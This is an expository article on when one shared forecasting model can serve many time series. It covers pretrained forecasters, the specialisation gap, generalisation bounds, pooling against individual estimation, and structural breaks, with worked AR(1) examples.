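# When one forecasting model is not enough: differences between time series and changes over time

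## Global models and the assumption of a common process

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as the weekly sales of one product in one shop or the electricity that one substation delivers each hour. Forecasting means estimating the next values of a series from what is known today, mainly its past values. Most organisations need more than one forecast. A retailer with 200 shops that each sell 5,000 products has a million sales series, and it needs a forecast for each to decide what to deliver. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, give server loads in a data centre and completed rides in each zone of a city as other examples.

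The retailer has to choose a horizon, the number of future steps to forecast, and a context window, the stretch of recent values the model receives as input. With a window of 104 weeks and a horizon of 4, a forecasting model is a function that takes in 104 numbers and returns 4. Many current models return a range for each week instead of a single number, but this changes little here. A data-generating process, a partly random mechanism that involves shoppers, prices, weather and habit, produces the values of each series. Nobody observes this process directly, but the retailer only needs the forecasting rule that follows from it, which is the function that gives the best forecast of the series from its past.

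### One model per series, or one for all

A local model learns from a single series and forecasts only that series. Exponential smoothing, which weights recent values more heavily than old ones, usually works this way, and so does ARIMA, which predicts each value from earlier values and earlier forecast errors. Our retailer would need to fit a million local models. A global model learns one set of parameters from every series in the collection and uses it to forecast all of them. Grouped models lie in between. For example, the retailer might train one on fresh food and another on toys. Montero-Manso and Hyndman place all three approaches on one scale according to how finely the forecaster partitions the collection, from one group per series (local) to a single group (global).

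A global model uses the same parameters for every series. Once trained, it can forecast each product from that product's own past alone.

The main statistical reason for pooling is that single series are short. Two years of monthly sales make 24 numbers, so a local model has only two Decembers to learn the Christmas peak from. Even a simple linear model will then fit noise. Analysts usually prevent this by restricting the model by hand, with assumed seasonal patterns or calendar effects, but nobody can do that for a million series. Pooling 5,000 products gives 10,000 product-Decembers. These are not independent, since one cold December affects the whole shop, but they hold far more information than two. Montero-Manso and Hyndman also point to the M4 forecasting competition of 2018, where top entries already used some form of shared model, mostly together with parts specific to each series.

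A shared model can also save work. Sen and Zhou (2025), in *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners*, describe the older practice of building a specialised model for each task as slow and dependent on expertise. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, is sceptical of many accuracy claims for large shared models but agrees that an organisation no longer has to build, tune and maintain a model for every series. Whether a shared model also saves computing depends on the alternative. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA need little computing and run quickly, as Hyndman notes, while a large network adds hosting costs and delays. The saving is much clearer when the alternative is a machine-learning model that has to be trained and tuned again for each dataset.

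### Pretrained forecasters

A pretrained forecaster, or time-series foundation model, extends the global model from one company's collection to series from many domains. Its developers train one network on millions of series and publish it for others to apply to new data. In zero-shot use, the user passes in the recent values of a series, called the context window, and gets a forecast without training the network on the new data. The parameters stay fixed, so the network treats a bread series and an electricity series differently only because their context windows differ.

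Much of the training data is synthetic or made by mixing real series. For Amazon's Chronos-2, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, used about 50 million mixed series and more than 20 million synthetic ones. The model has 120 million parameters, accepts up to 8,192 past values and forecasts 100 series in under a second on a mid-range graphics processor. Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 has 11.4 million parameters. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025), in *Moirai 2.0*, trained it on 36 million series with about 295 billion observations, and 30 million of those series are mixed. For TiRex-2, from the Austrian company NXAI and the university in Linz, Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *TiRex-2*, used about 30 million real series, 15 million synthetic ones and part of a public training collection.

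Google trained its TimesFM models on Google Trends, Wikipedia page views and synthetic series, about 100 billion points in total according to *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026). TimesFM-2.5, from September 2025, appears most often in comparisons. Its successor came out on 31 August 2026 and was trained on more than a trillion points, according to *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026).

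Unlike the other models, Toto 2.0, from the monitoring company Datadog, was trained without public data. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) describe five base models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Datadog's own server metrics, such as processor load and request latency, make up 42.5% of the training mix, and the rest is synthetic. They nevertheless offer Toto 2.0 as a general forecaster. Anyone who uses it to forecast hospital admissions is relying heavily on the assumption that one function can serve series of very different origin.

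### Measuring the error

The mean squared error, or MSE, averages the squared misses over the horizon. If the window ends at time $T$, the horizon is $H$, the true values are $y$ and the forecasts are $\hat y$, then

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h})^2 .$$

Mean squared error (MSE) gives large errors heavy weight because it squares them. It also depends on the scale of the data, so a product that sells in thousands far outweighs one that sells in tens in an average over both. Many researchers therefore rescale the values before computing MSE.

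The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, deals with units by comparing the forecast with a very simple rival. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season ago: next December will be like last December. (The plain naive forecast repeats the latest value.) Write $e_h=y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}$ for the miss at step $h$, and $q$ for the average miss that the seasonal naive forecast would have made over the history. With a season of $m$ steps,

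$$q=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{j=1}^{T-m}|y_{j+m}-y_j| ,\qquad \text{MASE}=\frac{|e_1|+\dots+|e_H|}{H}\Big/\,q .$$

If a product's monthly sales have typically differed by 10 units from the same month a year before, and the new forecasts miss by 8 on average, the MASE is 0.8. The denominator, here 10, comes from the history, so a value of 1 means the forecasts miss by as much as the naive method did on past data. If a series becomes more erratic after a change, even the best possible forecast can score above 1. Short histories also make the denominator unreliable. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated one seasonal process repeatedly and found that the denominator varied by about 33% from one run to the next with 24 months of data, against 9% with 200 months.

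Comparisons over many datasets often use another ratio, the model's error divided by the error of the seasonal naive forecast on the same test period. Ansari and colleagues subtract the geometric mean of these ratios from 1 to get a skill score, so a score of 0.3 means errors about 30% below those of the seasonal naive forecast.

### Level, scale and rule

Suppose the retailer's detergent and its new toy both sell 100 units a week on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and both sold 120 last week. Households have stocked up on detergent, so its sales next week will probably be weak. The toy's high sales are a sign of a craze, so its sales next week will probably be strong too. When different series follow different forecasting rules, there is heterogeneity across series. The literature often calls this spatial heterogeneity, even where no geography is involved.

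A one-line process is enough to put numbers on this. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, build their experiments on it:

$$x_t=\mu+\phi\,(x_{t-1}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average level, $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, and $\phi$ sets how much of this week's deviation from $\mu$ carries over into next week. If $\phi$ is $-0.5$ for detergent and $0.9$ for the toy, the best forecasts for next week are 90 for detergent and 118 for the toy.

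Nearly all pretrained forecasters first normalise the data. They subtract the mean of the context window from each value, divide by the window's standard deviation, forecast on that scale, and reverse the operation at the end. Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0 also compress extreme values with a function close to a logarithm. Normalisation makes a corner shop that sells 10 loaves a day comparable with a supermarket that sells 10,000. If the two series differ only in level and scale, one model can forecast both with no loss of accuracy. Normalisation does not help with the detergent and the toy, because last week's sales become +2 for both, while the best forecasts on the normalised scale are −1 for the detergent and +1.8 for the toy.

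Ignoring the difference increases the forecast error. If a global linear model uses only the latest week as input and is trained on equal amounts of both series, least squares gives $\phi=0.2$, halfway between their coefficients, and the model forecasts 104 for both products. Its MSE is 124 for detergent and 68 for the toy, whereas the right rule for each would give 75 and 19. Its average MSE is 96, while forecasting 100 every week without looking at the data gives an MSE of 100.

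A longer window helps because it contains evidence about $\phi$. With 26 weeks of sales, the standard error is roughly 0.17 for the detergent's coefficient and about half that for the toy's, which is small compared with the difference of 1.4 between the two coefficients. A function flexible enough to estimate $\phi$ from the window and then apply it will forecast both products well with one set of parameters. Pretrained networks seem to pick up this information. Choi and colleagues fed windows of 128 values with different $\phi$ to Chronos-2 and two other pretrained models, and a linear readout could recover $\phi$ accurately from the models' internal representations. The representations also changed steadily with $\phi$ after the researchers had standardised the windows. They did not measure whether this improved the forecasts.

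### Changes over time

Level, scale and rule can all change within a single series as well. Normalisation copes with slow changes in level because it recomputes the mean for every new window, but sudden changes are harder. One process that Ebrahim and colleagues simulate jumps by ten times the standard deviation of its noise, 70% of the way through the window. The window's mean is then three of these standard deviations above the old level and seven below the new one, and the window's own standard deviation is nearly five times that of the noise. Normalisation therefore shrinks the noise to about a fifth of its usual size, and the model still has to work out which level to continue from. The researchers deliberately put the jump inside the window, because no method, local or global, can forecast a jump that comes without warning after the window ends.

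Temporal heterogeneity means that the rule changes from one period to the next. Ansari and colleagues give the example of a shop that closes for an extended period. Before the closure, the best forecast for Saturday depends on past Saturdays. During the closure, the best forecast is zero regardless of past Saturdays. When the shop reopens, the old rule applies again. Each stretch during which the rule stays the same is called a regime. Chronos-2 handled the closure when it received a record of which days the shop was open along with the sales figures, but its forecasts were much vaguer when it received only the sales figures.

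### The assumption, stated exactly

Google's researchers trained the first TimesFM by running through all windows of each series and across all series and minimising the MSE, according to *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023). For a forecast one step ahead, such training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\big(y_{i,t+1}-f_\theta(w_{i,t})\big)^2 ,$$

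where $w_{i,t}$ is the context window of series $i$ at time $t$. The parameters carry no index for the series or for the time. Write $r_{i,t}(w)$ for the best forecast of series $i$ at time $t$ when its window is $w$. A global model can be as good as the best separate rules if there is a single function $r$ with

$$r_{i,t}(w)=r(w)$$

for every series, every time and every window that can occur there. In words, one function of the context window serves every series at every time.

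Montero-Manso and Hyndman describe the usual motive for global models in stronger terms, as assuming that all series come from the same process because the assumption pays off even when it is false. A common process would certainly be sufficient. It is more than the equation needs, as detergent and the toy show: their processes differ, and one function still serves both as long as the window tells them apart. (With the whole history as input, Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove, a global method can reproduce the forecasts of any set of local ones.)

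The assumption of a common process fails when identical windows require different forecasts. Sales of garden furniture and printer paper can look the same over eight weeks of winter, flat and slightly noisy, even though only garden furniture sales are about to triple. A 60-week window includes the previous spring, which distinguishes the two series. Lengthening the window helps less when the process itself changes over time. In the week after a rule changes, nearly every value in the window still comes from before the change, and a longer window only adds more of these old values.

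## What theory says about one model for many different series

Suppose several products have each sold 100 units a week for the same eight winter weeks. Half are garden furniture, whose sales are about to jump to 300, and half are printer paper, whose sales will stay at 100. A global model has to return one forecast for this window. The best forecast under squared error is 200, which is off by 100 for every series. An exact formula gives the size of this loss for any collection of series.

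### The best shared forecast and its cost

Let $X$ be the context window, $Y$ the next value, and $Z$ the process that produced the series. The model sees $X$ but not $Z$. A forecaster who knew that the process was $z$ would use that process's own rule, $f_z(X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,Z=z]$. Without that knowledge, the best function of $X$ under squared error is the conditional mean, which splits up by process:

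$$g^*(X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]=\sum_z P(Z=z\mid X)\,f_z(X).$$

So the best global forecast is an average of the process-specific forecasts, weighted by how probable each process is given the window. In *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a global model both inferring which process generated the window and forecasting given that process. A local model only has to forecast.

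The cost of not knowing $Z$ comes from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of $Y$ at a fixed window into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X,Z)\mid X\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(f_Z(X)\mid X\big).$$

The left side is the expected squared error of the best global forecast at that window. The first term on the right is the error of a forecaster who knows the process. Averaging over all windows gives

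$$\text{MSE}_{\text{shared}}-\text{MSE}_{\text{specific}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f_Z(X)\mid X)\big].$$

The specialisation gap is the error of the best shared forecaster minus the error of the best series-specific forecasters, given the same context window. It measures how much forecasts of the next value differ across the processes that remain plausible given the window. The gap is zero if the window reveals the process, or if all the plausible processes give the same forecast, for example because two products differ only in how noisy their sales are.

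A trained network can do worse than $g^*$. *Patch Attention Wisely* (2026), a study of attention-based forecasters, uses the standard identity that the error of any forecaster $g$ equals the error of $g^*$ plus the average of $(g(X)-g^*(X))^2$. More training data and a larger network can shrink the second term but not the specialisation gap, because $g^*$ already has the lowest error of any function of the window.

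### Two groups of series and one past value

Suppose every series in a collection follows the one-line process from before with mean zero, so each value is $\phi$ times the previous value plus noise. Half the series have $\phi=0.9$ and half have $\phi=0.1$. All have variance 1, so the noise variance is $1-\phi^2$, or 0.19 in the first group and 0.99 in the second. The model's only input is one past value, $x$.

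Since every series has the same mean and variance, $x$ gives no hint of the group, and both groups keep a probability of one half. The best global forecast is therefore halfway between $0.9x$ and $0.1x$, which is $0.5x$. A forecast of $cx$ for a series with coefficient $\phi$ has an MSE of $1-2c\phi+c^2$, so the errors are easy to work out:

| | Own coefficient | Shared coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
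| Series with $\phi=0.9$ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Series with $\phi=0.1$ | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The formula gives the same gap of 0.16. At a given $x$, the two rules' forecasts lie $0.4x$ on either side of the shared forecast, so their variance is $0.16x^2$, which averages 0.16 because $x^2$ averages 1. Adding a million series of the same two kinds would leave the shared coefficient at 0.5 and the gap at 0.16.

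Forecasting zero every time has an MSE of 1, so the second group would be better off with no model than with the shared one. This is negative transfer, in which training on other series makes the forecasts for a series worse. The effect is stronger for small groups. If only 5% of the series had $\phi=0.1$, the shared coefficient would be 0.86 and the average gap only 0.03, but the small group's MSE would be 1.57.

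The example depends on all series having the same variance. If both groups had the same noise variance instead, the 0.9 series would range more than twice as widely as the others, and an unusually large value would be evidence that a series belongs to the first group. Dividing each series by its own standard deviation removes that evidence, so normalisation can hide which process a series follows.

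### What a longer window adds

Suppose the latest value is 1.5. From that value alone, the best shared forecast is 0.75. If the value before it was 1.4, the two values are about five times as likely under $\phi=0.9$ as under $\phi=0.1$, and the best forecast rises to 1.15. If the value before it was $-0.5$, the pair is nearly 3,000 times as likely under $\phi=0.1$, and the best forecast falls to 0.15. Averaged over all pairs, using the second past value cuts the gap from 0.16 to about 0.08.

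With each further value, the odds in favour of the right group roughly double, on geometric average, for a series with $\phi=0.9$. For a series with $\phi=0.1$, they grow about nineteenfold per value, because such a series soon makes a jump that a series with $\phi=0.9$ would almost never make. The gap shrinks quickly but never reaches zero with a finite window.

The model can use this evidence only if its rule can change with the window, which is impossible for a linear model with fixed coefficients. The best fixed linear rule has an average MSE of 0.72 given two past values, and 0.69 even with an unlimited history. The best flexible rule reaches 0.67 with two values and approaches 0.59 as the window grows. *Patch Attention Wisely* makes the same point about attention, the mechanism by which a transformer network weights its inputs. For one known Gaussian system, the best forecast from a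 finite window is already linear, so weights that change with the input cannot reduce the error. They can help when several systems are mixed and the one at work can be identified from the history. Even then, they help only if they bring the forecast closer to $g^*$, and the fact that a network's weights vary with the input is not evidence that they do.

Butera and colleagues prove a general version of the window result. Suppose that the next value of each series depends on its last $P$ values plus independent noise, and that those $P$ values do not identify the process that generated them. Then a global model needs a window longer than $P$ to reach the lowest attainable error, which is the variance of the noise, though a longer window may not be sufficient. In the AR(1) example, where $P$ is 1, one past value is enough for a local model to be optimal but not for a global model. Long windows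 can therefore help a global model even when the distant past has no direct influence on the next value, although practitioners usually explain their benefit by long-range dependence, such as a yearly pattern.

To see whether real pretrained forecasters work this way, they gave Moirai 2.0 and Timer-XL the latest 24 hours of a series plus an older stretch of the same series that ended two weeks earlier. On most of the four datasets, which covered traffic, energy and climate, lengthening the older stretch reduced the error in much the same way as lengthening an ordinary window. The models evidently get useful information from data that are not adjacent to the forecast. This is only moderate evidence that they infer the underlying process. Traffic and electricity have strong daily cycles, which the older stretch shows directly, so the experiment cannot fully separate the use of a repeated pattern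 from knowledge of the process.

### Global and local methods can produce the same forecasts

The longer the window, the less a global model loses by using one function for every series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman consider the limiting case, in which the window is the whole observed history. They define a local algorithm as one that takes a single series and returns a forecasting function for it, and a global algorithm as one that takes the whole set of series and returns a single function. Their proposition states that for every global algorithm there is a local one that gives the same forecasts for the set, and vice versa.

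The first half is almost trivial, since a local algorithm can return the global function whatever series it receives. For the second half, suppose the local algorithm returns a function $f_i$ for each series $X_i$, giving the forecasts $f_i(X_i)$. If all the series are different, a single function $g$ with $g(X_i)=f_i(X_i)$ exists, because a function can assign any outputs to a finite list of distinct inputs. A lookup table or a polynomial of high enough degree would do. Identical series would be an obstacle only if their forecasts differed, and they can't differ, because a local algorithm returns the same function each time it receives the same series.

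That last step is specific to forecasting. In ordinary regression, two tasks can have the same input but different targets, as when houses with the same floor area have different prices in two cities. One pooled function cannot fit both tasks, though separate regressions can. In forecasting, the local algorithm's only input is the history of the series, which the global function also receives.

This equality breaks down when the window is short. Two series can have the same last value, $x=1.5$, but differ further back. A local algorithm learns from the whole of each history, so it can return $0.9x$ for one series and $0.1x$ for the other, giving forecasts of 1.35 and 0.15. A global function whose only input is $x=1.5$ has to give the same forecast for both. The local model doesn't need a long window at forecasting time because its parameters already store what it learned from the older data.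 Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore recommend giving global models a longer memory than local ones.

The proposition doesn't assume that the series are similar, but it is consistent with the specialisation gap because the two results use different benchmarks. The gap compares a shared model with forecasters who know the true rule of each process, while the proposition compares it with local methods that have to estimate that rule from the same data. If furniture and paper have had identical histories since the first day, no local method can tell them apart either, so the proposition holds because both approaches fail equally.

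The proposition establishes only that a suitable function exists. The function in the proof can be a table of the training series and their forecasts, which is useless next week, when every history has a new value at the end. The proof does not show that training on the pooled data would find a good function, or that one of manageable size exists. The forecasts that the function reproduces may also be poor.

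### Why pooling can generalise better

Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore turn to generalisation, the difference between a model's error on the data used to fit it and its expected error on new data. A procedure that chooses among many candidate functions is more likely to pick one that fits the past by luck. Suppose that there are $K$ series, each with an effective sample size of $n$ (smaller than its length, since neighbouring values are related). The local method chooses a function for series $i$ from a set $\mathcal{H}_i$, and the global method chooses one function for all series from a set $\mathcal{J}$. If every error lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

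$$E^{\text{local}}_{\text{out}}<E^{\text{local}}_{\text{in}}+\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log|\mathcal{H}_i|+\log(2/\delta)}{2nK}},$$

$$E^{\text{global}}_{\text{out}}<E^{\text{global}}_{\text{in}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{J}|+\log(2/\delta)}{2nK}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on the fitted data and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error on new data. The two expressions differ only in the number of candidate functions. A local method that picks one of three functions for each series picks one of $3^K$ combinations for the collection of $K$ series. Its complexity therefore grows with the number of series, which cancels the benefit of a larger $K$ in the denominator. The complexity of a global method stays constant as series are added.

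With 1,000 series, an effective sample size of 100 and $\delta=0.05$, the local method's error on new data can exceed its error on old data by up to 0.074, compared with 0.005 for a global method that picks one of three functions. The global method could choose among $3^{1000}$ functions before its guarantee became as weak as the local one, which is a strong argument for complex global models. Montero-Manso and Hyndman also compare how many past values the models can use. If one number per past value defines a model, a global model can use as many past values as all the local models together, so a thousand local models with three past values each correspond to one global model with 3,000.

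There are several steps between these bounds and a practical recommendation:

- The comparison starts from equal errors on the fitted data. With one past value the global linear model of the example has an average error of 0.75 on old data as well as on new, and low complexity cannot remove a misfit that is already there.
- The bounds assume that the series are independent. Products in one shop are not, since they share weather and customers, so the advantage of pooling is smaller than the formula suggests.
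- They are upper limits. A better bound does not guarantee a better forecast, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman call their use of bounds to compare methods a heuristic.
- They concern the average error over all series. For one series taken by itself, with the same candidate functions available to both methods, the local method has the better bound, because the global one has to fit the other series too.

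The last point matters most when series differ, because a global model can have a lower average error and still do badly on the 5% of series that follow a different rule.

Grouped models fit into the same framework. If an analyst fixes the groups before looking at the data, the complexity term counts one function per group and lies between the local and global cases. Even random groups can then be a useful way to add complexity, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested them. Choosing the groups from the data adds further complexity because a collection can be divided in so many ways. Montero-Manso and Hyndman's worst-case bounds then become too loose to be informative, so they give no theoretical support for clustering.

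### Heterogeneity against estimation error

The bounds do not give the length of history at which separate models become better than a shared one. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, answer this for linear models. They let each series have its own coefficients, which scatter around a common mean, and compare least-squares estimates from the $T$ observations of each series alone (individual estimation) with one set of coefficients for all series (pooled estimation). With many series, the average squared forecast errors are approximately

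$$\text{individual: }\ \bar\sigma^2+\frac{h}{T},\qquad\qquad \text{pooled: }\ \bar\sigma^2+\Delta .$$

The average noise variance $\bar\sigma^2$ is unavoidable. The term $h/T$ is the error from estimating coefficients on a short series, and it vanishes as the series grows longer. The heterogeneity term $\Delta$ is the error from using the wrong coefficients for most series, and it does not vanish however many series or observations there are.

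If the unit-variance AR(1) series have the more similar coefficients 0.6 and 0.4, the pooled coefficient is 0.5, which is off by 0.1 for every series, so $\Delta=0.1^2=0.01$. A coefficient estimated from $T$ values has a variance of about $(1-\phi^2)/T$, which is $0.64/T$ in one group and $0.84/T$ in the other, or $0.74/T$ on average. This equals $\Delta$ at $T=74$. With 24 months of sales, separate estimation adds 0.031 to the expected squared forecast error and pooling adds 0.01, so the retailer should pool even though it knows that the products differ. The advantage disappears after about six years of monthly data. If the local model also has to estimate the average level of each series, its added error roughly doubles and the break-even point moves to about 148 months. For the coefficients 0.9 and 0.1, $\Delta$ is 0.16 and the break-even point is near four observations. The approximation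 is poor at such short lengths, but separate estimation is clearly better for almost any usable history.

Differences between the series' forecasting rules therefore justify giving up a shared model only if they are large compared with the error in estimating them.

$\Delta$ depends on the size of the coefficients as well as their spread. If the noise is the same, series with a higher $\phi$ vary more, so least squares gives them more influence on the pooled coefficient. With coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 and a noise variance of 1 in both groups, the pooled coefficient is 0.77 rather than their average of 0.5. The series with coefficient 0.1 then lose about five times as much from pooling as those with 0.9. Pesaran and colleagues calculate $\Delta$ for coefficients spread evenly over an interval of width 1. It is 0.117 when the interval is centred on 0.3, and 0.328 when it is centred on 0.4999,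 so that some series come close to a random walk.

The result that $\Delta$ never vanishes is for a pooled model that applies one fixed linear rule to every series. A flexible neural network shared across the series can adapt its rule to the window, so its gap falls as the window lengthens.

In *Nowcasting and aggregation*, Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025) consider a forecaster who needs only a total, and estimate current economic growth in the euro area from the data of 19 countries. They also split the forecast error into estimation error, a bias from heterogeneous coefficients and irreducible noise, but here the bias is a weighted sum over countries, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. In the AR(1) example with coefficients 0.9 and 0.1, suppose a boom has lifted every series to the same value $x$. The shared rule is too low by $0.4x$ for half of them and too high by $0.4x$ for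 the other half, so the forecast of the average has no bias. If the series move independently, the bias and the noise average out at the same rate, and the relative loss is as large as it is for individual series. A shared model may therefore be accurate enough for planning a warehouse's total capacity but too inaccurate for deciding how much of each product to deliver.

### Combining the two forecasts

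Near the break-even point the individual and the pooled forecast are about equally good and err for different reasons. An average of both can then beat either. Pesaran and colleagues put a weight $\omega$ on the individual forecast and $1-\omega$ on the pooled one, with the same $\omega$ for all series, and derive the weight that minimises the average squared error:

$$\omega^*=\frac{\Delta-\psi/T}{\Delta+h/T-2\psi/T}.$$

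The term $\psi/T$ reflects how the errors of the two forecasts move together. It is zero when past noise does not influence the predictors, and it is small in the AR(1) example. Without it the weight is simply $\Delta/(\Delta+h/T)$, the share of heterogeneity in the sum of the two costs. For the coefficients 0.6 and 0.4 the combination works out as follows:

| Observations per series | Cost of pooling | Cost of separate estimation | Weight on the individual forecast | Cost of the combination |
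|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.24 | 0.008 |
| 74 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.73 | 0.003 |

The gain from combining the two forecasts is largest, at one half, when they are equally accurate. When the series are very short or very long, one forecast is so much better than the other that combining them adds little.

Empirical Bayes applies the same idea to the coefficients themselves. It treats the coefficients of all series as draws from one distribution and estimates the mean and variance of that distribution from the collection. Then it pulls each series' own estimate towards the mean. With a single coefficient, the weight on the series' own estimate is

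$$\frac{\Omega}{\Omega+\sigma_i^2/(T q_i)},$$

where $\Omega$ is the variance of the coefficients across series, $\sigma_i^2$ the noise variance of series $i$ and $q_i$ the average square of its predictor. Suppose that 24 months of data for a product with a true coefficient of 0.6 happen to give an estimate of 0.8. The variance $\Omega$ is 0.01 and the weight is 0.27, so empirical Bayes uses $0.5+0.27\times0.3=0.58$. With 240 months of data the weight would be 0.79. Unlike the common weight $\omega^*$, this one adapts to each series, and a noisy series borrows more from the others. Pesaran and colleagues found that combinations and empirical Bayes beat separate estimation for most series in their data on house prices and consumer prices.

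Both methods give each series its own coefficients instead of using a single function with fixed parameters. This resembles what a flexible global model does inside its context window, where it also starts from what is typical of the collection and moves towards the individual series as evidence accumulates.

### Deciding from data whether to pool

In practice nobody knows $\Delta$ or $h$. Econometricians have often based the decision to pool on a test of whether all series have exactly the same coefficients. With enough series, this test detects tiny differences and leads them to reject pooling even when pooling gives better forecasts.

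*Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (Kutta, Schumann and Dette, 2025) estimates the difference between the forecast errors of pooled and individual models and puts a confidence interval around it. If the whole interval for pooled minus individual error lies below zero, the data favour pooling, and if it lies above zero, they favour separate models. An interval that includes zero leaves the choice open. The paper avoids a hypothesis test because which method has the lower error depends on the particular data in hand, and the two errors are exactly equal with probability zero, so the usual null hypothesis of equality makes little sense.

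The average squared difference between the individual and pooled forecasts overstates heterogeneity, because individual estimates scatter around the pooled one even when all the true coefficients are identical. Kutta and colleagues show that this average approximates $\Delta+h/T$, the heterogeneity term plus the estimation term. They therefore estimate $h/T$ separately and subtract it twice, which leaves $\Delta-h/T$, the quantity that determines whether pooled or individual forecasts are more accurate.

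The same correction matters for the combination weights, because Pesaran and colleagues estimate $\Delta$ with this uncorrected average. Its error is of order $1/T$, which is harmless for long series but as large as $\Delta$ near the break-even point. For coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 and 74 observations, the estimate would be near 0.02 instead of 0.01, and the weight on the individual forecast would be near two thirds instead of one half. The combination would still be more accurate than either forecast alone, with a loss of about 0.0056 compared with the optimal 0.005.

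The interval allows the noise to be related over time and across series, which the bounds of Montero-Manso and Hyndman do not, and there can be many more series than observations per series. In simulations with two groups of different coefficients and independent noise, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference in 95% to 97% of cases. When all the coefficients were equal, the intervals were too wide and contained it in about 99% of cases or more. For short series with noise that persisted over time, the intervals could miss the true difference too often because the estimate at their centre was inaccurate. With 500 series, coverage was 87% with 15 observations per series and 96% with 30.

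Kutta and colleagues assume that the predictors are independent of the noise, which is a serious restriction for forecasting. This can hold for a regression of sales on temperature, but it fails when the predictors are past values of the series, since those values contain past noise. They expect similar results under weak dependence but do not prove them. A retailer who compares autoregressive models therefore has no guarantee that the interval is valid, even for the simple AR(1) example. Comparing both methods on held-out data is still the safer way to decide.

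## What theory says about a process that changes over time

If each series follows one rule throughout, the forecaster only has to identify that rule. If the rule changes partway through, the forecaster faces two separate problems. It cannot predict a change that nothing in the earlier data indicates, and after the change it has to decide how much weight to give the old data.

### Switches that the history does not announce

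Suppose a machine draws either 0 or 1 kilowatt. At every step there is a 2% chance that its operator switches it to the other level, whatever happened before. If the latest reading is 0, the best forecast of the next one under squared error is 0.02, and if it is 1, the best forecast is 0.98. On steps without a switch the squared error is only 0.0004. On steps with a switch it is 0.96. The average is

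$$0.98\times0.02^2+0.02\times0.98^2=0.0196 .$$

That error is small for a series with a variance of 0.25, but the 2% of steps with a switch produce 98% of the total squared error. No forecaster that sees only past readings can do better, even one trained on a million machines. Repeating the latest value gives an MSE of 0.02, so knowing the switching rate barely improves one-step forecasts.

Switching matters more at longer horizons. The chance of at least one switch within 12 steps is $1-0.98^{12}$, or 21.5%, and a forecaster can't tell from the readings which forecasts a switch will spoil. For a machine that is now off, the best forecast rises to 0.19 by the twelfth step, a value the machine never takes. Its MSE at that step is 0.156, against 0.194 for repeating the latest value. There is a 37% chance that 50 past readings contain no switch, so a local model fitted to them may have no basis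 for estimating the switching rate. A global model can learn the rate by pooling data from other machines, but it still can't predict when a machine will switch.

If the operator switched the machine exactly every 50 steps, a model could predict every switch from the history, and a long enough window would bring the error to zero. Road traffic has both predictable changes, such as rush hours, and unpredictable ones, such as accidents.

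### How much old data to keep after a break

Suppose a series has fluctuated around a constant level for 90 observations, with a noise variance of 1. Then the level shifts by $\delta$, and 10 more observations arrive. The forecaster has to estimate the new level. The mean of the 10 new observations is unbiased but imprecise. The mean of all 100 is precise, but nine tenths of it come from the old level. The two estimates add the following amounts to the expected squared forecast error:

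$$\text{new data only: }\ \frac{1}{10},\qquad\qquad \text{all data: }\ (0.9\,\delta)^2+\frac{1}{100} .$$

They are equal at $\delta=1/3$, so keeping the old data helps if the shift is below a third of the noise's standard deviation and hurts if it is above. This is the same trade-off between heterogeneity and estimation error as before, with the old regime in place of the other series.

The forecaster can also keep some of the old data. With $v_1$ old and $v_2$ new observations, the added error is

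$$\Big(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\Big)^2\delta^2+\frac{1}{v_1+v_2} .$$

With 10 new observations, keeping all 90 old ones is best for shifts below about 0.24. Keeping at least one old observation is still worthwhile for shifts up to about 1.05. The last column below shows the result of averaging the mean of all 100 observations and the mean of the 10 new ones.

| Shift | All 100 observations | 10 new observations | Best single window (old observations kept) | Average of the two means |
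|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.100 | 0.042 (90) | 0.041 |
| 0.33 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.078 (8) | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.213 | 0.100 | 0.090 (3) | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.100 | 0.099 (1) | 0.235 |

Discarding the old data never adds more than 0.1 to the loss, while keeping all of it after a large shift adds many times that.

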